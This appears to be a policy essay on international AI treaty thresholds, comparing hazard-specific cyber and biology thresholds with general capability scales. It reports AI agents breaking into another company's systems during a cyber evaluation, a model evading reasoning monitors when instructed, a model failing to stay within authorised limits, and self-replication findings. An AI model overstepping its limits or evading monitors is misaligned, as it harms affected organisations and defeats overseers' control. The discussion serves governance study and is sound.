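The clearest example of a hazard listing in use is OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, would reach this threshold. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

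The evidence came from benchmarks and expert testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

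This is strong evidence of ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the model met its threshold. The threshold refers to flaws of every severity in "many" critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. Other testers could have seen the same results and waited for more evidence. A treaty that copied the wording would need to specify how many systems count as "many".

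The policy also requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but it linked that pause to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls, and a large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra with its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

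Outsiders cannot easily judge whether this amounted to the halt the policy requires, because OpenAI wrote the standard and decided when the company had met it. Under the policy, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A treaty with the same entry would have to give at least one of those roles to someone outside the company.

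Astra's safeguards were substantial. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and added software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Constantin reports that this monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to.

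Astra shows an advantage of separate entries. OpenAI could restrict the model's advanced cyber abilities and still release it broadly for other work. A single general scale with one set of duties for its top tier would have made that harder. The separation was incomplete, though, because OpenAI applied the new monitoring to every external use of Astra in which the model works with tools, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses.

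Astra's release conditions also show the difference between ability and added harm. Astra reached the ability threshold whether or not the public could use its advanced cyber skills, but how much harm it adds depends on how well the refusals, vetting and monitoring work. A harm threshold like Google DeepMind's would require an estimate of that added harm, which OpenAI has not published.

OpenAI has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for reasons beyond its list of hazards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety reviews at each stage of development and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. A model can fail one of these reviews without gaining any new ability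 in biology, cyber attack or AI research, so a treaty that copied only the hazard thresholds would miss the kind of problem that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

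## Do dangerous capabilities rise together with general capability?

Writing and testing a separate threshold for each hazard takes a lot of work, and much of it would be unnecessary if models gained dangerous abilities in step with general ability. A single threshold on a general scale would then pick out the same models as the separate hazard thresholds. If models often gain one kind of ability without the other, a single threshold puts duties on harmless models and misses dangerous ones, as it did with the invented models B and C.

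Almost all the evidence that dangerous capabilities rise closely with general capability comes from conventionally trained general-purpose models. The link is weaker among models of similar general capability, and developers have deliberately broken it by removing dangerous knowledge from a model or by building specialist models that can do little outside their specialty.

### How much one factor explains

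To look for a common ability behind benchmark scores, researchers use methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. Suppose 96 models each take 12 benchmarks. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component, and calculates its share of the total variation. In a table of random numbers that size, the share would rarely exceed 15%. If every benchmark put the models in the same order with the same relative gaps between them, it would be 100%.

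Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran this analysis on a leaderboard from July 2026 and got 79.4%. The second component was too small to distinguish from chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single dominant factor. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found one too in *Safetywashing*, where they analysed base models and chat models separately. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

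| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Recent ones used in the ECI | About 50% |

The results for 156 and 96 models are not independent, since both use scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch's figure is probably lower because its benchmarks are more varied, including tests of vision and computer use, and because Epoch had to estimate many missing scores.

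*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that principal component analysis is also biased, because it treats all variation as shared, including the quirks and measurement errors of single benchmarks. A factor model separates out this benchmark-specific variation. Its leading factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation in Zhu's data and 72% in Kearns's, which came from an older leaderboard of open models.

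These percentages are more useful for a treaty when converted into correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The share that the first component (the general factor) explains is the average of its squared correlations with the benchmarks. A share of 79% therefore implies a typical correlation of about 0.89 between a benchmark and that factor, and 50% implies about 0.7. If a hazard test behaved like an ordinary benchmark, its correlation with a general scale would probably fall in that range.

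### The effect of release dates

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. A table that includes both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5 will show strong correlations between almost any two tests, even if the two tests rank models released in the same month differently. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizon, whose data run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks that Epoch compared was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

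Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When he removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 models, the size of this drop is uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

Zhu stresses that the date trend includes real progress, so removing it does not show what the "true" factor is. Removing it is still informative for a treaty, because an inspector would seldom have to compare GPT-4 with Claude Opus 5. The difficult cases would be models released within a few months of each other, on either side of the treaty's threshold, and the general factor is a weaker guide to those.

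Zhu mainly studied whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure something that a general score leaves out. A treaty drafter would ask much the same question about hazards. His two tests had different results. The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. But when he hid each one in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, describing each model with three factors accounted for 81% of the variation in the hidden scores, compared with 77% for one average score. This advantage appeared with the simple linear methods that fitted best and reversed with methods based on decision trees.

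A general score predicted most of what the economic benchmarks measured, and a fuller profile improved the prediction slightly. If cyber and biology tests behaved the same way, a single scale would give a good first estimate of a model's hazards but would be a poor basis for a final decision about a model near a threshold. However, neither Zhu's 12 benchmarks nor the other factor analyses from 2025 and 2026 include a test of a dangerous ability, so their findings apply to hazards only by analogy.

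### Hazard tests compared with general scores

Ren and colleagues gave each of their chat models a general score based on the 12 ordinary benchmarks. They compared it with the model's results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. The correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cyber security. The paper prints them as negative numbers because it scores the test in reverse, so that a model with less of this knowledge counts as safer. WMDP results correlated about as strongly with training compute, from 0.83 to 0.91.

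For comparison, pairs of ordinary benchmarks in the same data had an average correlation of 0.68. So in 2024, a general score predicted a model's hazardous knowledge at least as well as one ordinary benchmark predicted another.

The result is a limited guide to today's models. The sample ranged from a weak version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to the much stronger Mixtral 8x22B, and a wide range of ability raises correlations just as a wide range of dates does. WMDP also tests knowledge, while recent worries concern what a model can do over many steps with tools. The laboratory trial with novices suggested that knowing the answers is different from being able to do the work.

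Newer models allow a rough check of whether cyber attack capability rises with general capability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open-weight models with the closed models that performed most like them. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The table adds each model's ECI score from Epoch AI.

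| Open-weight model | Its ECI | Closest match on short cyber tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.0) and GPT-5.3-Codex (156.2) | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

The index predicted cyber ability to within about four points, or three to four months of progress at the frontier. Some of that gap may be noise, because each ECI score has a margin of about two points either way. But even a gap this small could change a classification. A general threshold at 154 would have covered Claude Opus 4.6 and left out GLM-5.2, although the two did equally well on the short tasks and anyone can download GLM-5.2. The index erred in the other direction with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which scored higher on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did worse on the simulated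 network.

Four or five pairings are too few to establish a correlation. AISI also says that its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, and it cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

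If dangerous capabilities inherently rise with general capability, a developer could hardly build a model that was excellent at general work and poor at cyber attack, so a single scale would stay reliable whatever developers chose to do. If the two rise together only because developers keep improving the same mix of abilities, a company that changed its priorities, perhaps because of the treaty, would make the scale less reliable.

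Epoch has what it considers weak evidence for the contingent view. The second component in its data, which was only borderline significant, separates models that do well at computer tasks and badly at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the reverse profile. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

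To separate the two explanations, Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. Hazardous biology may come close to such a test, because no AI company is known to train its models to help with weapons. If so, the high correlation that Ren and colleagues found for biology suggests that models pick up dangerous knowledge as a by-product of general training, which favours the deep view. But most WMDP questions are close to ordinary advanced science, which developers do train for. Cyber attack is a poor test, because finding and exploiting software flaws depends on programming skill, which companies work hard to improve.

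### Cyber ability in 2026

Two closely related abilities can still progress at different speeds for a while. AISI measures cyber progress with a time horizon like METR's, set at an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

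The ECI showed no similar break, and its best score kept rising by 14 points a year, as it had since September 2024. This linear rise is compatible with time horizons doubling at a steady rate, because each extra point multiplies the horizon by about the same factor. In spring 2026, only the cyber measure clearly departed from its own trend.

GPT-5.5 is the better of the two examples. It scored 158.7 on the ECI, 2.2 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. That gain is close to the 1.9 points expected over seven weeks at a rate of 14 points a year, but GPT-5.5's cyber results were well above the trend.

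Mythos Preview is harder to interpret because Epoch publishes a cyber score for it but no general ECI score. By Anthropic's own figures, general ability also rose nearly three times as fast as usual with this model, so unusually fast growth in a single general factor could explain at least part of its cyber results.

AISI is cautious about the size of the break. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could not measure the limit of its ability. AISI also had few human timings for those tasks, and it does not know whether the two models began a faster trend or were an isolated jump. Other measurements support the general direction. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and described Mythos Preview as a major advance in writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research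 estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, but the strongest models mentioned there are from February, before the jump.

A general scale could have missed this jump partly because, as Epoch AI notes, the benchmarks behind the general ECI include almost none on cyber security. Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to build a cyber index. Drafters who chose a general threshold in February 2026 based on the cyber ability of models at that level would have had to revise it by May. A treaty with a general scale would therefore still need regular hazard tests to check that its threshold corresponded to the same danger.

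### How many models a single line would misplace

An invented example shows why a high correlation can still leave many errors at a threshold. Suppose 1,000 models each have a general score and a hazard score, and the two scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each forms a bell curve. The treaty sets its threshold at the top tenth of general scores, but the parties care about the top tenth of hazard scores. How many of those 100 hazardous models does the threshold catch?

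| Correlation between the scores | Hazardous models caught | Hazardous models missed | Other models caught | General line needed to catch 95 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 | 31 | 31 | Top 24% |
| 0.7 | 47 | 53 | 53 | About the top half |

Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the two scores, the general line misses nearly a third of the models above the hazard line. At 0.7 it misses more than half. Errors are this common because most models above either line are only slightly above it, so a small difference between a model's two scores is enough to put it above one line and below the other.

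The parties could catch more hazardous models by lowering the general line. At a correlation of 0.9, they would have to put duties on about 240 models to catch 95 of the 100, and roughly 145 of those models would not be above the hazard line. At 0.7, they would have to cover about 500 models. Covering that many might be acceptable if the duty were a short report, but it would be hard to defend if the duty were a ban.

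The relationship appears weaker when only strong models are compared. In the same example, a correlation of 0.9 across all 1,000 models falls to about 0.65 among the 100 with the highest general scores. Epoch warns about this effect in narrow ranges of models. A correlation measured across many years of AI progress will therefore overstate how well a general score separates the leading models from one another.

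The example is only an illustration, since real models come in families, their scores do not follow a bell curve, and the top tenth is an arbitrary place for both lines. The errors are also less serious than the counts suggest, because many of the missed models would be only just above the hazard line and, at a correlation of 0.9, few would be far below the general line. Imperfect tests also make two abilities look less closely related than they are, although inspectors would have to classify models with the same tests.

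### Removing dangerous knowledge

The correlations above describe models whose developers were not trying to separate dangerous abilities from general ones, so they do not predict what happens when a developer tries to.

One method is unlearning, further training that removes particular knowledge from a finished model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model's score on WMDP's biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from about 58% to 57%. In the example above, this model would have dropped far on the hazard scale but hardly at all on the general one.

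Unlearning mostly hid the hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous ability by training an unlearned model on as few as ten unrelated examples. An inspector who tested only the released version would have misclassified the model.

Filtering the data before training is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about biological threats removed. The filtered models knew much less about those threats and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards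 had withstood.

This is the closest real example of Model B, and it shows that general ability and dangerous biology don't have to rise together. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing biology from the ordinary biology that remained, and nobody has published a similar experiment at that scale.

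Filtering also probably works better for some hazards than for others. Much of the danger in biology depends on specific knowledge, which a developer can try to find and delete. The skills behind cyber attack and automated AI research are the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for, so removing them would damage the product. If so, a general scale would be a more stable guide to cyber attack and AI research than to biology, even though cyber ability moved ahead of the general scale in 2026.

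### Specialist biology models

Specialist models can have dangerous capabilities without general capability. The drug-discovery model described by the OPCW's working group could propose toxic molecules but had no general ability to measure. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used models trained on DNA sequences to design the whole genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These models cannot answer a question in English. The developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, which suggests that they saw a risk of the models being used to design harmful viruses.

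None of the factor analyses in this area could have found these models, because they all exclude models with too few benchmark scores. Zhu kept only models with scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks, and Epoch's analysis also required eight scores. These rules are sensible for studying general-purpose models, but the resulting high correlations are not evidence about models that never take the tests.

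A specialist model usually does only one part of a dangerous task. Someone still has to choose a target, interpret the designs, make the molecule or organism and get it to work, and that person may need expert training or help from a general-purpose model. The danger may therefore come from combining the two kinds of model. A general model that is weak in biological design could use a specialist model as a tool, even though neither would score high on the other's tests. A treaty with a general scale would already need a separate entry for specialist biology models, and would also have to specify whether testers may connect the general model to them.

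### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would run the same general benchmarks and hazard tests on a large, varied group of current models, with equal effort to bring out each model's abilities. The group would have to include small models, filtered models and specialized models, because the existing correlations leave them out and are therefore hard to apply. AISI already runs the necessary cyber tests, but it has published comparisons for only a small number of models.

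Researchers could then apply Zhu's two tests to hazards with little change. They would remove the date trend and check whether the cyber or biology tests form a separate factor. Next, they would hide those tests and see how well general scores predict them. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, so each prediction could use the other three. A study of hazards should hide all the hazard tests at once, because a treaty with only a general scale would have no hazard tests to predict from.

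The study would also have to be large. If it covered 100 models and put the hazard line at the top tenth, only ten models would be above the line. If a general threshold missed three of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

To test whether filtering can stop a dangerous ability from rising with general capability, researchers would need pairs of models that differ only in filtering and are as large as today's leading open-weight models. They would measure how much money and skill it takes to restore the missing ability, with and without search tools. If O'Brien and colleagues' result held at that size, it would be strong evidence that a general scale misclassifies filtered models. If the ability could be restored with little money and skill, Model B would belong in the top tier.

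Biology is the hardest hazard to study in this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* did not set a biological threshold because of a gap in testing, and the same gap makes it hard to calculate a trustworthy correlation. Once every strong model scores near the top of a written test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so a correlation calculated from them could be low even if biological and general capability were closely linked.

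## Which scheme is easier for states to agree on and check?

A single scale sorts models less accurately than separate hazard tests, but states might still prefer it if its simplicity left them less to negotiate and inspect. OpenAI's Pachocki wants one measure that every company can track. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the American government measure models with a unified metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

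### Counting the decisions

For each entry in a schedule, negotiators have to settle at least four things: what it covers, how to test for it, where the threshold lies and how to revise it. That means at least four decisions for a general capability scale, 12 for three separately listed hazards and 36 for the nine-item list that Scholefield and colleagues quoted.

This count makes the general scale look simpler than it is. The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, so negotiators would have to accept them all, argue over each one, or let a private organisation choose. A perplexity scale needs a test text, and a model trained mostly on Chinese will predict Chinese text better than one trained mostly on English, so Beijing and Washington would have reason to argue over the mix of languages. The parties would also have to justify setting the threshold at 150 rather than 155, which they could do only with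 evidence about particular dangers.

States can agree on hazard-specific listings one at a time, whereas a single scale leaves them with nothing if they cannot agree on it. Suppose that negotiators have a 90% chance of settling each decision, independently of the others. They would have a 66% chance of completing the general scale and only a 28% chance of completing all three hazard entries. But they would have a 96% chance of completing at least one hazard entry, which they could sign while they kept negotiating the others. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichoks without reopening the rest of the lists.

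The 90% figure is invented and probably too favorable to the general scale, because a single measure for everything would affect more interests than a test for cyber attack alone. But a treaty that lists three hazards and has finished only one entry leaves the other two uncontrolled.

Drafters also tend to leave the hard decisions until last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* finds that one leading developer's proposal for regulation is much vaguer about measurement methods, threshold definitions and who would do the assessing than about matters such as overriding other laws.

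Revising thresholds would be harder for states than for companies. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, a month after admitting that the old wording, read literally, covered too much. A treaty body with many members could not move that fast, and separate listings by hazard would give it several thresholds to maintain.

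### What the experts favoured

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, provides the broadest evidence on how experts would design thresholds. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 379 experts to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. The table converts their answers to a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

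| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Capability thresholds should have several tiers | 0.90 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be at least two tiers of training-compute thresholds | 0.24 |
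| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
| There should be a single training-compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The experts clearly preferred separate thresholds for separate capabilities. They also wanted more than one tier but had no preferred number. About a quarter were neutral on having more than two tiers of risk thresholds, and about 14% answered "I don't know" when asked whether compute thresholds should have at least two tiers.

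These answers are only indirect evidence against a general capability scale, because the survey's published results include no statement about one. The closest is the statement about a single compute threshold, and many experts distrust compute for reasons specific to that measure. The survey also predates OpenAI's perplexity proposal by two years. Of the experts who gave a location, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France, so their answers are weak evidence of what China would sign.

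Participants disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. Those from companies slightly opposed using it to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Company participants were also less supportive than the others of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 versus 1.33). Governments consult their industries before signing treaties, so the firms covered by a simple compute rule might resist it.

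In a public consultation with 45 participants, 12 praised compute thresholds for being quantifiable, but only three mentioned simplicity. Twenty-five objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 said compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also held a workshop on risk tiers, which Caputo and colleagues wrote up. They give an example with four tiers ("acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable") but don't fix the number of tiers, because the right number depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. They want governments and public deliberation, not companies, to decide that. In a treaty, societies with different tolerances would have to agree on it.

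Separate listings would use different kinds of tier for different hazards. For cyber attack, where incident records exist, each tier would combine a probability with an amount of harm. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For hazards that nobody can quantify, experts would write out harmful scenarios, and a model would go in a lower tier if only part of a scenario appeared. Where even that is impossible, the tiers would rest on capability tests alone. Each hazard would also need a safety buffer below its threshold, and the buffer would grow with the measurement error. Under this plan the entries in a listing would differ in form as well as content, so negotiators could reuse little of one when writing the next.

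### What an inspector would have to see

The experts agreed more strongly on the statement about outside verification than on any other. But Schuett and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear what information the verifiers would need. They expect this information to include details of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the thresholds.

For a biological threshold, even the test questions are sensitive. Testers want to know whether a model can help with the hard steps in making a pathogen, so a reader could learn from good questions which steps experts consider hard. The model's correct answers would help a weapons programme even more. The reasoning behind the threshold may also be secret. Schuett and colleagues note that much of the work on how attackers might use AI is not public, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed than companies to estimate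 what malicious groups can do. Those estimates would come partly from intelligence agencies. Western governments kept the Novichoks off the chemical lists partly to protect such sources, and they would be very unlikely to share the evidence behind a biological threshold with a rival.

Some cyber tests are easy for governments to share, such as those on a simulated company network, which contains no real secrets. But the tests that mattered for OpenAI's Critical threshold involved real software, in which GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws. A foreign inspector who watched such a test would learn a working attack on a widely used browser. The parties could require testers to report each flaw to the software's maker first, but once the maker had fixed it, nobody could repeat that part of the test.

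A general score reveals much less. It shows how a developer compares with its competitors, which is commercially sensitive but would not help a terrorist. According to Hindustan Times, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A treaty could limit this disclosure by letting inspectors see the score and publishing only whether the model was above the threshold.

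Checking a perplexity score is still awkward because the inspector needs access to the base model, which companies often keep private, and text that no developer has trained on. OpenAI used its own code as test text. Outsiders do not have that code, and if OpenAI shared it, other developers' future models could learn from it. Ivanov's study suggests using text written after training ended. Some years' text might be easier to predict than others', though, so the inspectorate would have to run a few old models on every new test text to keep the scores comparable.

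Enforcing a cap on training would require more access than checking a score, because inspectors would have to be present during training to ensure that developers stop before they build a forbidden model. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. It argues that these simple methods would make it extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. Such inspections would also expose a company's methods, which are worth more to a competitor than its score. A hazard-specific listing avoids this only if its duties begin at release, since duties that apply during development, such as OpenAI's Critical safeguards, require the same kind of access.

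Neither scheme works on a model that inspectors do not know about. Bello points out that companies use their most capable models internally before release, or without ever releasing them, so a treaty would have to oblige developers to declare models whether or not they sold them.

### What governments have learned by testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, has already tried to test the same models in the same way. It ran a pilot exercise on two testing platforms to see how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry.

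Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on the third exercise, which tested AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages and had people and other AI models judge whether the agents behaved safely. The human judges sometimes disagreed about the same record, for instance on whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people.

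In the other part, on cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-source models on 119 hacking and coding tasks, with ten attempts at each. They changed the prompts, tools and other settings one at a time, and most of these changes made little difference. This would make a treaty easier to agree on, because inspectors would not have to settle every detail. The choice of benchmark mattered most, but negotiators would have to agree on that anyway.

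The rule for counting successes would also need careful wording. On the larger of the two benchmarks, one model solved 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not all, and the other model did so on 49%. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, so it would probably pass under a rule that requires one success and fail under a rule that requires a majority.

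The test conditions would also need regular revision. The models in this exercise gained almost nothing from budgets above one million tokens, but the much stronger models that the UK institute tested in 2026 were still improving at 100 million. Tests run with a treaty budget based on the joint exercise would have badly underestimated those models.

Testers in the same country can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line by copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and, as Bello reports, found that none had. Teams that measure a model's perplexity on the same text should get almost exactly the same number, because the calculation involves no judge and no chance. An index like the ECI falls between these two in reproducibility, because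 it averages out some of the noise in its benchmarks but is still affected by any disagreement over how to run them.

Perplexity would also take far less computing and labor to check. At the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the cyber tasks could use about three billion tokens for each model. Measuring perplexity requires a model to read the test text only once, so a ten-million-token text would use about 1/300 as many. The fraud and leakage tests also produced about 2,800 records for people to judge, and a trial that measures uplift needs volunteers and a laboratory. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted developers to check thresholds before release, at regular intervals and with every new version. Under separate hazard listings, each of those checks would cover several hazards. The ECI would save less than perplexity because it requires running many benchmarks.

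The joint exercises have shown that friendly governments can agree on a method when nothing depends on the results. They have not settled the hardest political question, which is whether rivals could accept a result that restricted one of their own companies. The third exercise's listed participants included neither China nor the United States, although an American agency supplied the version of one cyber benchmark that the exercise used. The institutes also relied largely on public benchmarks, and they called the models "Model A" and "Model B" because the results were not the main point. Secret tests would make it harder for rivals to accept a result. The AI Futures Project suggests including some private benchmarks in its general measure to make cheating more difficult. That would help a government that trusts its own testers, but a rival state would have to trust the score without being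 able to check it.

### What rival states might accept

The political case for listing hazards is that every government fears some of the same things, such as a terrorist with a new virus. A listing can address that danger without restricting translation, tutoring or drug research. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety jointly proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. All five are based on specific dangers rather than overall ability. They concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyber attacks, or deceive their makers and regulators.

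But the scientists did not have to supply tests, and they were not speaking for governments. The shared fear is weaker for some hazards than for others. Many states carry out cyber attacks themselves, and automated AI research may be the quickest way to gain an advantage over a rival. Biology probably offers the most common ground, but it is also the hazard for which researchers have been unable to set a numerical threshold.

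The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also favours narrow thresholds, but its reason is that a broad slowdown could deprive the world of economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. It proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and encouraging companies to move resources elsewhere when a threshold is exceeded.

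A general cap is attractive because it is clear and covers everyone. Governments would not have to prove that a rival's model was dangerous in a particular way, and a state above the limit could not argue that its model was meant for medicine. But the cap would also hold back the tools that companies sell and armies use, and its effect on each country would depend on how advanced that country's AI was when the cap began.

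*AI breakout time*, an essay modeled on the old nuclear deal with Iran, describes two kinds of pause. One would freeze each company at its current level, and the other would let the laggards catch up with the leader before stopping everyone. On the ECI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is nearly seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Freezing both would make that gap permanent and give China little reason to sign. If the pause instead stopped everyone at GPT-5.5's level, a Chinese developer improving at the frontier's usual pace would close the gap in about six months, and the United States would give up its lead. A threshold for a specific hazard has a similar effect on the countries that lead in that capability, but much less of their economy depends on it.

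Companies have not agreed on this either. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman presented OpenAI's staff with three proposals that the industry had discussed in the autumn of 2026, and getting all the leading developers to agree on one looked difficult. Much of the difficulty comes from how strict a cap is. A general scale that only required developers to report their strongest models would burden states far less, and they could probably agree on it sooner.

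Governments have begun to ask for thresholds without choosing a scheme. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold they have not jointly defined.

### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

In October 2026 a dispute over vocabulary made a common definition harder to reach. President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September that defines "super intelligence" as the technologies covered by the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration was pressing other governments to adopt the new name. In a statement on 17 October, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both terms and used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead.

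Under the American order, a spam filter is super intelligence. Bello complains that the new usage leaves no word for a level of ability that should bring closer checks. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for such a level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, uses it for AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, which no current system can do.

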